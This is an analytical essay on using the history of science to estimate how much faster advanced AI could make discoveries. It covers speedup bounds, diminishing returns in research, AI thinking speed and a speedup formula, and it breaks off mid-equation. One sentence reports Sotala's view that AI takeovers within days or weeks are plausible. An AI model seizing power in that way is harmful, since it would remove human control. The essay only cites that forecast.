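# Can the history of scientific discovery tell us how much faster an advanced AI could make progress?

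## The question and the form of the argument

People who forecast the effects of advanced AI often use the history of science to estimate how much faster discovery could go. They pick a past period, imagine a better thinker working then, and ask how much sooner that thinker would have made the same discoveries. For example, how soon would a far better reasoner, given what physicists knew in 1900, have reached the physics of 1925?

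In August 1900, some 800 people met in Paris for the first large international congress on physics. They discussed the electron and radioactivity, both discovered only a few years earlier, and the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies, which no theory yet fitted. They also discussed the failure of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 to detect the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves. By the end of 1925, physicists had the quantum, special relativity, the atomic nucleus, general relativity and a first consistent version of quantum mechanics. People who think experiments limited the speed of progress may guess that a better reasoner would still have needed twenty of those twenty-five years, while those who think physicists were slow to understand the evidence they already had may guess a few weeks.

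The imagined thinker is a *counterfactual reasoner*: faster or more able than the people of the time, and placed at a past date with specified evidence and tools. The choice of evidence and tools matters a good deal. Ernest Rutherford inferred the nucleus in 1911 from the way alpha particles bounced off gold foil, an experiment nobody had run by 1900. A reasoner with only a library of 1900 could at most have guessed at the nucleus, but one who could also direct the laboratories of 1900 might have ordered the experiment, since Rutherford had identified alpha rays in 1899.

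The *speedup factor* is the time that progress took with human reasoners, divided by the time it would take with the better reasoner. If the better reasoner makes the twenty-five years of progress in five years, the factor is five.

Forecasters turn to the history of discovery because they want to estimate how much AI will speed up progress in the coming decades, and they have no long record of AI-run science to use instead. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He guesses that they would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a broader forecast of a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and uses history to convey what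 that would be like. If the events of 1925 to 2025 were compressed into the ten years after 1925, people would walk on the moon in mid-1929, the first atomic test would follow the discovery of fission by about 200 days, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Politicians would still think at their usual speed. Most institutions could probably carry on as they are if progress sped up by a factor of 1.2, but many could not if it sped up by a factor of 10.

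### At most, at least, about

Claims about the speedup need different evidence depending on whether they give an *upper bound*, a *lower bound* or a best guess. If the premises hold, the speedup cannot exceed an upper bound ("at most five times faster") and must at least reach a lower bound ("at least five times faster"). An example of a best guess is "about five times faster".

To defend the upper bound for 1900, one has to show that any reasoner, by any route, would have needed five years. Showing that physicists waited five years for some result isn't enough. The bound fails if a better reasoner could have saved time in even one way, such as by finding the same information in published measurements, thinking of a quicker test, or reaching the theory without that result.

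One faster route is enough to set a lower bound on the speedup. If someone can describe a path from the evidence of 1900 to the physics of 1925 that takes five years or less, and can show that a given reasoner would have found it, the speedup for that reasoner is at least fivefold. The second condition is hard to show, because anyone who knows the answer can see which clues pointed to it, but a reasoner in 1900 would also have faced all the clues that pointed elsewhere.

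A best guess needs a fair sample of ordinary discoveries, showing how long each took and what held it up. Famous cases are not a fair sample, because the names we remember are those of the people who got there first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays argue for the power of reasoning from little data, concedes this in *Einstein's Speed*, on the site Read the Sequences. Einstein's success can help set a lower bound, because it shows that a feat was possible, but it is poor evidence about the average.

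Stating the answer in years causes some confusion, because a lower bound on time, such as "at least five years", is an upper bound on speed. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human expertise and finds no practical lower bound on the time AI would need to reach superhuman capability, and so no useful upper bound on speed. Sotala concludes that takeovers within days or weeks are "within the range of plausibility", but the lack of an upper bound is not a reason to expect anything that fast. The finding also concerns how quickly an AI could become capable, and Sotala thinks that physics in particular would probably need new experiments.

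### Four premises

Spelled out, the historical argument runs:

1. Progress at a past time had a measurable rate.
2. The AI exceeds the reasoners of that time by a stated factor.
3. Progress responds to that factor in a known way.
4. The relation still holds for future AI.

Estimating the rate of progress takes judgement, both about how much physics advanced between 1900 and 1925 and about whether that pace was typical. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that science advances only linearly even while its resources grow exponentially. The rate also depends on which fields are counted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats overall progress as an average across fields. By that measure, a century's worth of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely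 on simulation moved fast enough.

Published figures for how many times better an AI would be than humans measure different things. Amodei assumes that each copy takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, estimates from physical limits that minds could be tens of thousands of times faster than ours, or more. The Forethought paper counts total research effort, human and AI combined. An argument that takes its factor from one of these measures and its effect on progress from another is therefore flawed, regardless of the historical evidence.

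Most of the disagreement is about how progress responds to the factor. Hardly anyone who has worked through the question accepts the simplest assumption, that a reasoner ten times better makes progress ten times faster. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast cuts the ride to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster. No vehicle could make it more than three times faster.

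According to the same page, the hour in the shop can be shortened, because a good enough thinker can sometimes replace a slow test with a quick one or find that earlier observations already contain the answer.

Forethought's paper assumes that progress rises much less than one-for-one with research effort. In its model, which comes from growth economics, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. Achieving a century of progress in a decade, a tenfold speedup, therefore requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. To allow for experiments and equipment, the paper rounds this requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiplies it by ten. The extra factor of ten is a cautious assumption, not a measurement of how much experiments slow progress.

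Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same speedup factor of 100. He reasons that experiments and hardware need a minimum amount of time and a minimum number of repetitions, while many projects can run in parallel. If he is right, a limit on the speedup applies to a particular stretch of work, and there need not be a single limit for science as a whole. A factor estimated from twenty-five years of physics may not fit a single year or a whole century.

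The last premise is that the result from the past also holds for the future, and it can be wrong in either direction. An upper bound based on 1900 may be too low for an AI that has computer simulation and automated instruments. Amodei expects intelligence to get around some limits over time, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. A lower bound based on 1900 may be too high, because the open problems have changed. Particle physicists today have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

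Both camps can accept all four premises and still reach very different estimates of the speedup. Suppose the reasoner of 1900 thinks a thousand times faster than the physicists did but cannot speed up experiments. If the physicists spent twenty of the twenty-five years waiting for evidence and five thinking, the reasoner finishes in a little over twenty years. That is a speedup of 1.25, and thinking a million times faster would not raise it noticeably. If they spent one year waiting and twenty-four thinking, the reasoner finishes in about a year and nine days, a speedup of roughly 24. If all the evidence was available from the start, the reasoner finishes in nine days, and the history sets no upper limit on the speedup. These results differ only because each case makes a different assumption about what the physicists were waiting for.

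Yudkowsky's short story *The Failures of Eld Science* is at the far end of this range. A teacher in a future era asks why physicists went wrong about quantum theory for over thirty years and suggests that a month should have been enough, which implies a speedup factor of at least 360. The teacher reasons that a month has 28,800 waking minutes, enough for 5,760 original thoughts at five minutes each, and that no single problem could require so many. But the teacher also stipulates that the experimental evidence was already sufficient. Under that assumption only thinking takes time, so a very large factor follows almost automatically. The thirty-year figure is also open to dispute, because the error Yudkowsky has in mind is the failure to adopt the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which many physicists still reject.

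The record from 1900 to 1925 falls between the two extremes. Some of the evidence was in print before the Paris congress: the Michelson–Morley result, the regular pattern of lines in the hydrogen spectrum, the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), and the small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained. Other evidence came later. Physicists got the gold-foil results around 1909, and in 1914 James Franck and Gustav Hertz showed that electrons lose energy to mercury atoms in fixed amounts. These dates don't show how much of the time physicists spent waiting for experiments to become possible. About ten years separate the identification of alpha rays from the gold-foil experiment, partly because sources and detectors had to be built and partly because nobody had thought to look for particles bouncing back. A faster thinker could have directly shortened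 only the second part of the delay.

### Finding, confirming, building

"Faster progress" can mean finding theories sooner, confirming them sooner, or building technology from them sooner, and the three need not speed up together. For general relativity, these steps spanned about sixty years. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915. Arthur Eddington and Frank Dyson tested it on new data from the solar eclipse of May 1919 by measuring how much the sun bent starlight. Engineers first had to account for it in navigation satellites in the late 1970s.

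People who think reasoning set the pace of discovery are usually thinking of how long it took to find a theory, rather than to confirm it. The page on experiments at If Anyone Builds It argues that waiting for the eclipse blocked no real scientific progress, because general relativity already accounted for Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could tell that it was right. The page puts the wait at eight years, but it was three and a half from the finished theory. Eight is about right counting from 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction of the bending of light that was half the correct size. The date of confirmation is also uncertain. The page says the eclipse measurements agreed precisely with Einstein's prediction, whereas *Einstein's Speed* describes them as too imprecise to verify the theory reliably, and favourable to it essentially by luck. If *Einstein's Speed* is right,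 confirmation took much longer than the textbook date suggests.

There is a mathematical reason to distinguish finding a hypothesis from confirming it. In *Faster Than Science*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a search among all equations that fit into 32 bits, about 4 billion of them. If every equation starts out equally likely, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds on a hypothesis, then raising the correct equation to a probability of 10 per cent takes about 29 bits. Raising it from 10 to 90 per cent takes a little over 6 more. Most of the evidence is needed to find an idea worth testing, and comparatively little to test it, so a reasoner who gets more out of existing evidence would gain most in finding. Real starting odds are nothing like equal, so these proportions apply only to the toy case.

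Thinking faster often does not shorten the time needed to confirm a hypothesis. Researchers who need an eclipse to test a prediction must wait for one, though a reasoner with better instruments might have chosen another test. Drug trials are harder to get around, because somebody has to give people the drug and observe its effects. Amodei notes that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, argues that about two would have been enough, and allows roughly a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well. Even that year, though quick for medicine, would be a very long wait for a mind running at a hundred times human speed.

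Building things also requires factories, materials and labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects physical production to accelerate later and more slowly than thinking, partly because physical tasks are more varied and data on how people do them is expensive to gather. The moon landing and the atomic bomb make the century-in-a-decade forecast vivid, but both had to be built, and the forecast could be met by a century's worth of progress largely in mathematics and simulation.

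As it stands, the question about 1900 is only about finding theories. If the reasoner must also confirm general relativity, the answer has to include time for an eclipse or another test possible with the instruments of the day. If it must produce the transistor, which rests on quantum mechanics, the human time to beat runs from 1900 to 1947.

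## What the historical record shows about rates of discovery

Estimating how soon someone could have reached the physics of 1925 does not require a measure of progress, because the speedup factor is a ratio of two lengths of time. A forecaster does need a measure to apply that factor to other work, as in "a century of progress in a decade", or to estimate how much more progress would come from more research effort. People have tried counting papers, citations and famous discoveries, measuring economic productivity, and asking experts to rank discoveries. Science has grown a thousandfold by some of these measures and has hardly sped up by others.

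### Papers, people and famous discoveries

In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, the historian Derek Price (1951) added up the papers listed since 1900 in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarised new work in physics. The total grew exponentially between the wars, and Price put the usual doubling time of a growing literature at ten or eleven years. He also found that the literature on determinants and matrices, a small branch of mathematics, doubled every 11.8 years from a single paper in 1760 until about 1880, then grew by roughly the same amount each year. Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth* recounts that Price, in a 1963 book, found that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century, though he knew this could not last. Science Surf's *Doubling time* quotes the sociologists Robert Merton and Harriet Zuckerman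 as saying that the number of scientists doubled about every fifteen years.

All of these are counts of activity. Price warned that such measurements are easier to make than to interpret, and suggested that the number of papers in a field follows the number of people working in it. His physics curve stays close to a smooth exponential even through the years when Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger created quantum mechanics. Price concluded that sudden advances by individuals make no significant difference to the growth of the literature. Paper counts are therefore little help in estimating how much sooner a better reasoner would have made those advances.

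Counts of important work grow far more slowly than the scientific literature or workforce. Phil Goetz, who has argued against the idea that change keeps accelerating, looked at citations, discoveries that historians of science thought worth mentioning, and perceived social change. Goetz judged that important knowledge doubled only every 50 to 100 years between 1600 and 1940. In 25 years, a literature that doubles every 10.5 years grows about fivefold and a workforce that doubles every 15 years grows about threefold, but knowledge that doubles every 50 to 100 years grows by only 20 to 40 per cent.

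Goetz also used four lists of significant advances to estimate how many each scientist produced. By this estimate, advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the yearly number of recognised advances stayed about the same. The fall comes almost entirely from growth in the number of scientists, which Goetz guessed had matched growth in the number of journals. That guess may be too high. Chollet cites figures by which the number of scientists doubled every 50 years up to 1900 and then grew tenfold every 50 years, an increase of only about 400-fold from 1800 to 2000. On those figures, advances per scientist would still have fallen about 400-fold.

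A bigger problem is that the length of a list of great discoveries hardly depends on how many there were. A textbook has room for only so many names, and physics gets one Nobel Prize a year. Citations have a similar limit, because researchers can read only so many papers and tend to cite those that others already cite. In 2018, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen instead asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their field was more important. Physicists favoured discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s over later ones, and Chollet now points to this survey as support for his view. But the survey compares only prizewinners, so it would not detect it if the tenth-best discovery of a typical recent year were as good as the best of 1920.

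Critics also object that lists of discoveries undercount recent ones, because a discovery's importance often becomes clear only decades later, when people put it to use. Historians then credit it to the year when someone made it. This is a good reason to distrust an apparent slowdown since 1990, but undercounting cannot explain most of the fall that Goetz reports. If output per scientist had stayed constant, the lists would have to be missing 999 of every 1,000 recent advances. The objection also does little to weaken comparisons between periods that are both well in the past, such as Chollet's judgement that physics advanced no more from 1940 to 1990 than from 1890 to 1940.

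### Rescher's logarithm

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a law out of the contrast between growing effort and steady output. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains how Rescher reached it in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries rises in a straight line over time while the resources for science grow exponentially. He inferred that discoveries grow as the logarithm of resources. If K is the number of first-rate discoveries so far and R is the total effort spent so far, then

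K = a log R + b,

where a and b are constants for the field. When R grows exponentially, log R rises by the same amount every year, and so does K. Each doubling of total effort yields the same number of discoveries, and each doubling costs as much as everything spent before it. This is a strong form of *diminishing returns*, in which each further unit of research effort yields less progress than the one before.

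Rescher later stated the same relation, in which each equal addition to knowledge requires scientists to multiply their information by the same factor. Doubling knowledge under this law means squaring the information, so a field with a million items of information would need a trillion. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer of Rescher's book *Epistemetrics* doubts that anyone can measure knowledge well enough to establish such a law. Rescher treats a theory as a tool and judges its importance by how often people use it or, for a published theory, cite it. But a rarely used tool may matter more than one in daily use if nothing else can do its job, and authors sometimes cite a bad idea many times to discredit it.

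In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested Rescher's logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, measuring output by the number of first-rate contributors and effort by the total number of contributors. The logarithm fitted except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square root fitted better. The difference is considerable, because under a square-root law quadrupling the workforce doubles the output, however large the field already is. The returns also fluctuated a good deal instead of declining smoothly. When Wagner-Döbler measured output in mathematics by new formulas, theorems and axioms instead, the returns were constant or even increasing.

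So the law holds roughly for mature fields if one counts only top-level work. Even under this law, AI could make progress much faster, at least at first, if it raised effort suddenly. If effort has been doubling every fifteen years, all past effort equals about 22 years of work at today's annual rate. If annual effort then jumps a thousandfold and stays there, total effort grows 47-fold in the first year. That is about five and a half doublings, which would have taken 83 years at the old pace. The second year brings another 15 years' worth of progress, and the tenth brings a little over two years' worth.

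This calculation leaves out duplicated work and the time that experiments take. But the same law gives an 83-fold speedup in the first year and about a twofold speedup in the tenth. Past progress was steady because effort grew steadily, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if effort jumped.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Economists have looked for outputs that are easier to measure than important discoveries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studies industries, products and firms, and defines research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. In nearly every case, the paper found that the number of researchers had risen a lot and research productivity had fallen sharply.

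The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35 per cent a year. The industry kept up this rate from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it needed more than 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher therefore contributed less than one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, which means that research productivity halved about once a decade.

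The result depends on measuring progress in chips as percentage growth but researchers as a headcount. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If output is instead the number of transistors added, productivity per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, reports that many people raised this point at a conference with Michael Webb, one of the four economists. Webb replied that a discovery naturally gives a percentage improvement. A new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller in one dimension lets 5 per cent more of them fit on a chip, whether the chip previously held a hundred or a million.

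Webb's answer is reasonable for chips, but it means that the eighteen-fold fall is in percentage improvements per researcher. Treating it as a fall in discoveries per researcher requires a further argument. The blog Nintil also points out that including Intel sharply lowers productivity growth in some versions of the calculation, so part of the fall may reflect one company getting worse at research. The economists' preferred figure is around the middle of their estimates.

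Data from other areas, which don't depend on Intel, show a similar pattern. Research on crops grew between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the definition, while soybean yields kept rising by about 1 per cent a year. Across the US economy as a whole, researchers became about 25 times less productive over some ninety years, according to Slate Star Codex's interpretation of the results.

Alexander thinks the main reason is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. In the seventeenth century, one man discovered phosphorus using urine. To make element 117, an international collaboration shipped a rare isotope of berkelium from Tennessee to Russia and bombarded it with a special isotope of calcium, and the resulting atoms lasted for milliseconds. Discoveries in a field can also become harder within a few years. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick,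 needed little more than a flake on a surface with a few wires attached. Later ones required physicists to stack clean sheets of graphene and boron nitride in exact positions without letting the layers touch in the wrong places.

### Chollet, Alexander and Yudkowsky

Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, used the same pattern to argue in 2012 that an AI improving itself would not set off an explosion of progress. In his view, the first people in a field make the discoveries that have the most impact for the least effort, and each major discovery multiplies the effort needed for the next, so resources must grow exponentially just to keep progress linear. An AI with fixed resources would therefore soon stagnate, while one with exponentially growing resources could make linear progress, as science has, or do better if its resources grew fast enough.

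Chollet supported this with a simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He calls this an exponential decline, but if it were, the third figure would be 120. The results are closer to a decline in which the second researcher achieves half as much as the first and the third achieves a third as much, which would give 801, 400 and 267.

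If each researcher's impact were a fixed fraction of the previous one's, total progress would approach a ceiling, and exponential growth in the number of researchers would only bring it there sooner, not make progress linear. If instead the second researcher had half the impact of the first, the third had a third, and so on, total progress would grow as the logarithm of the number of researchers, as in Rescher's law, and exponential growth in researchers would produce linear progress. Chollet's verbal argument, that each discovery takes some multiple of the effort of the last, also leads to the logarithm. His simulation is weak evidence either way. He chose the distributions himself because he lacked data, and he admits that the model still needs testing. In the model, all researchers also have the same ability and know in advance how much effort each discovery will take and how much it will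 matter.

Alexander goes further, arguing on Slate Star Codex that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs should be the default expectation. He rejects the idea that progress should rise in proportion to the number of researchers. If it did, and ten early psychologists made ten great discoveries in a generation, today's hundred thousand would make a hundred thousand. US economic growth, which was 2 per cent a year in 1930, would have reached 50 per cent with 25 times as many researchers, and someone who made $30,000 in 2000 would have made $50 million in 2018. Alexander finds the same pattern in sport. The number of local marathons has grown from two in 1900 to over 800 today, but the record has not fallen any faster.

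These examples rule out proportional returns, but they do not show that returns are logarithmic, because many kinds of diminishing returns lie between the two. Alexander is less pessimistic about the future than this may suggest. When people objected that the supply of researchers must run out, Alexander answered that trends often continue despite such objections and that AI may soon provide the researchers. If so, AI might only keep progress on its past trend. Whether it does more depends on how fast the supply of AI researchers grows and how good they are.

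In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet wrote that physics had advanced about as much in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950, that mathematics was not moving significantly faster than in 1920, and that medicine had made linear progress for decades. He explained that training takes longer as knowledge grows, specialities get narrower, and improving one part of a system exposes a bottleneck in another. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

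Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, which he doesn't expect would hold back a unified AI, and concedes that physics may be running out of things to discover. But he rejects Chollet's more general claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, citing the exponential growth of world economic output.

Chollet and Yudkowsky can both be right about the data, because Chollet counts discoveries and Yudkowsky measures their combined effect. If each discovery raises productivity by a fixed percentage, a steady stream of discoveries makes the economy grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt uses this assumption to explain both Moore's law and the rising cost of new drugs. On this account, research has logarithmic returns in both cases, but improvements to chips multiply together while approved drugs add up. Chollet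 and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI would also be limited to the pace of human researchers.

### More people or better reasoning

The number of researchers rose by a factor of hundreds or thousands over two centuries, while their brains stayed the same. The historical record therefore contains much evidence about how adding researchers affects the rate of discovery, but very little about how better reasoning would affect it. The counterfactual argument depends on the effect of better reasoning, because it is about a better thinker rather than more ordinary ones. This is a more serious objection to using the record than undercounting, since it would remain even if historians could count discoveries perfectly.

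Adding people can bring little extra progress for reasons that have nothing to do with how hard the problems are. A thousand people repeat each other's work and have to share their ideas through talk and papers. In Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes in the MIRI reply that one somewhat better player can beat a thousand times as much brain. This was only one game, and science divides into separate tasks far better than chess does. But anyone who estimated the value of chess ability by adding average players to the World team would have got a figure much too low.

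The explanations for falling research productivity all fit the same curve but have different implications for AI. Some people at the conference Alexander attended thought that a few outstanding researchers make nearly all the progress, so adding merely competent ones increases the number of researchers but changes little else. If so, the record is almost no evidence against large returns to ability, and millions of outstanding AI researchers could make a big difference. Others blamed grant-writing, long postdoctoral positions and poor funding decisions, much of which an AI might avoid. Alexander objects that neither explains the whole pattern, because population growth should have produced more geniuses too, and institutions would have had to get steadily worse in every field since ancient Greece.

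He prefers the explanation that the easy discoveries are gone, but this doesn't tell us why the remaining ones are hard. Element 117 was hard to make because it required rare isotopes and an accelerator, which even a better reasoner would have needed. A theorem may be hard to prove only because nobody has found the right idea. Studies that compare the number of researchers with the number of results cannot distinguish between these two kinds of difficulty.

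Chollet also argues in the later essay that if brainpower limited problem-solving, people with exceptionally high IQs would achieve proportionally exceptional things and solve the great outstanding problems, and in practice they don't. Yudkowsky replies that humans differ very little from one another compared with what is possible, and that nobody could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human would walk on the moon. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything that people had learned about the game. This disproves any general rule that the best humans mark the limit of ability, but Go is an easy case for a fast learner because the program could play as many practice games as it needed without waiting for the outside world.

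Yudkowsky does not expect progress to rise in proportion to speed either. He guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but ran their experiments on ordinary computers, might make progress 50 times faster. He thinks that running today's research on computers a thousand times faster would speed it up by at most a factor of 5. Neither number comes from data, but they show that someone can accept steep diminishing returns and still expect a very large speedup. The philosopher David Thorstad counts the eighteen-fold fall among his reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. However, in a comment on *Summary* (Harris 2024), which summarizes Thorstad's argument, Jaime Sevilla notes that standard growth models with strong diminishing returns still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most economically useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI.

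The computer is the nearest thing in the record to a large change in ability. Chollet noted in 2012 that computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, yet he estimated that knowledge in computer science was only a few times broader and the stock of algorithms only a few times better. This is better evidence for a modest speedup than the growth in the number of scientists, because a faster computer lets the same person do more. But those computers mostly sped up calculation, and people still chose the problems and thought of the algorithms at the same speed as before.

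## What it means for a reasoner to be ten or a thousand times faster

An AI could outdo the physicists of 1900 by thinking the same thoughts faster, by running many copies at once, or by having better thoughts. Forecasters often combine these advantages into one number, such as "a thousand times", although they have different effects. A hundred physicists working for a year cannot always do what one physicist could do in a hundred years, and perhaps neither would arrive at general relativity.

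Extra researchers cannot fully replace extra speed, because some discoveries have to come after others. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this serial causal depth. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone discovered electricity. Yudkowsky judges that an extra decade helps human science far more than extra scientists do. A faster reasoner gets the equivalent of extra decades, at least for thinking.

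Extra researchers may not replace better ones either. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the standard model in growth economics adds up all research in units of effective labour. It therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

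Most published multipliers describe either speed, like Amodei's 10 to 100 times, or quantity, like Forethought's 600-fold growth in research effort. Quality is harder to measure, and forecasters often count a better researcher as several average ones, an equivalence Tadepalli rejects.

### How fast AI models think

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, explains why it is misleading to infer AI's thinking speed from its hardware's clock speed. People often argue that AI should think millions of times faster than humans because neurons fire up to about a hundred times a second, while an AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second.

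A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip performs a long series of matrix multiplications, most of which need the result of the one before. Each takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently, and a typical large model needs about 200 in a row. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, which allows more copies of the model to run but doesn't make any of them faster. According to a comment under the post, 50 tokens is about 20 words, while a person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second. By that measure the model wrote 20 times faster than a human, although computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster.

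Models have since become faster. Alderson, a software developer, recalls leading models "crawling along" at 30 to 60 tokens a second and says this changed sooner than expected. Willison (2026) noted in February that OpenAI was serving GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a programming model, at over 1,200 tokens a second. The startup Taalas had built a chip for a single small model from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, and ran it at 17,000 tokens a second. At 20 words per 50 tokens, these speeds are about 500 and 7,000 times faster than human typing. The writer Gwern uses such demonstrations to argue that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, so an AI no cleverer than a person could still be much faster.

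Typing speed is a rough yardstick, though. People think faster than they type, and a model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once. Speed also trades off against quality, since a smaller model takes less time per token but makes more mistakes. According to another comment under the post on clock speeds, chess programs on ordinary computers could play as well as the best humans in 1997, but only with orders of magnitude more time to think. The first AI able to do a given kind of research might likewise be slow at it. It is reasonable to assume that an AI thinks ten to a thousand times faster than a scientist, but nobody has measured this for the kind of thinking that led to quantum mechanics.

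### The speedup formula

Fortunately, the speedup often depends little on the exact figure. Suppose a discovery took people T years. Let p be the *thinking share*, the fraction of that time that they spent on reasoning, and let the rest be waiting for observations, instruments or experiments. If an AI thinks k times faster and can also shorten the waiting by a factor of m, it needs pT/k years for thinking and (1 − p)T/m years for waiting. Dividing T by the sum gives the speedup factor:

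S = 1 / (p/k + (1 − p)/m)

As k grows, the thinking time shrinks towards zero and S approaches a ceiling of m/(1 − p).

| Thinking share p | Cut in waiting m | S if k = 10 | S if k = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.7 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9.1 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If people spent half their time thinking and half waiting, and an AI could shorten only the thinking, an AI that thinks ten times faster would make progress 1.8 times faster, and one that thinks a thousand times faster would make progress about 2 times faster. The faster AI would make progress about 10 times faster if it could also cut the waiting to a fifth, or if people had spent 90% of their time thinking instead of half.

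The shopping trip in If Anyone Builds It is the case p = 2/3 and k = 10, with travel in place of thinking. Travelling ten times faster makes the whole trip 2.5 times faster, and no travel speed could make it more than 3 times faster. If the shopper also brings a list and spends half an hour in the shop instead of an hour, the trip takes 42 minutes, which is 4.3 times faster than the original, and the limit rises to 6.

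A scientist can similarly plan ahead to spend less time on experiments. One suggestion on the same page is to replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run in parallel. Another is to skip the tests and build a device that will work whichever of the ten best guesses is right. Better thoughts therefore raise both k, because the reasoner wastes less time on wrong ideas, and m, because it needs fewer or shorter experiments. A reasoner that is merely fast can also spend some of its extra thinking on planning experiments, so k and m are not fully independent.

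When k reaches mp/(1 − p), the remaining thinking takes as long as the remaining waiting, and S is half its ceiling, so any further increase in thinking speed can at most double S. With m = 1, this happens at k = 1 if people spent half their time thinking, at k = 9 if they spent 90 per cent and at k = 99 if they spent 99 per cent. Uncertainty about p can make the same factor-of-two difference, because the ceiling is twice as high if p was 0.95 as it is if p was 0.90.

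The formula also shows what some forecasts assume. If waiting time stays the same (m = 1), Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold speedup from AI researchers who think a thousand times faster requires a thinking share of about 98 per cent. With a share of 90 per cent, the researchers would have to cut their waiting to about a fifth to reach the same speedup. Amodei's tenfold speedup in biology, with minds a hundred times faster than ours, requires a thinking share of about 91 per cent if nobody shortens the experiments. That seems high for biology, so the forecast depends heavily on AI finding ways to shorten experiments.

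Thinking speed matters most in fields where p is close to 1. In 2013, Yudkowsky gave theoretical mathematics as the clearest example, and particle physics and astronomy as the opposite. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might make little extra progress, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. His rough test for other fields is whether work stops at night. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, but most laboratories close so that people can sleep, which suggests that researchers hold up the work more than equipment does. Even so, the bottleneck may not be how fast they think, because much laboratory work is manual and cells keep growing after the staff have gone home.

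The formula assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. If physicists wait ten years for an eclipse and spend five of those years thinking about what it will show, counting the years of thought gives p = 0.5 and a maximum speedup of 2. But a faster thinker would still have to wait the full ten years. So p should include only the time when thought alone was holding up the discovery. Historians rarely record this, although the dates of a discovery and of the evidence behind it give some indication.

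### What a million copies are worth

If a million copies of an AI work on a problem, many will have the same ideas. Growth economists allow for this with an exponent, written λ. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, give the usual equation, here with c for its constant:

(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(−β) I^λ

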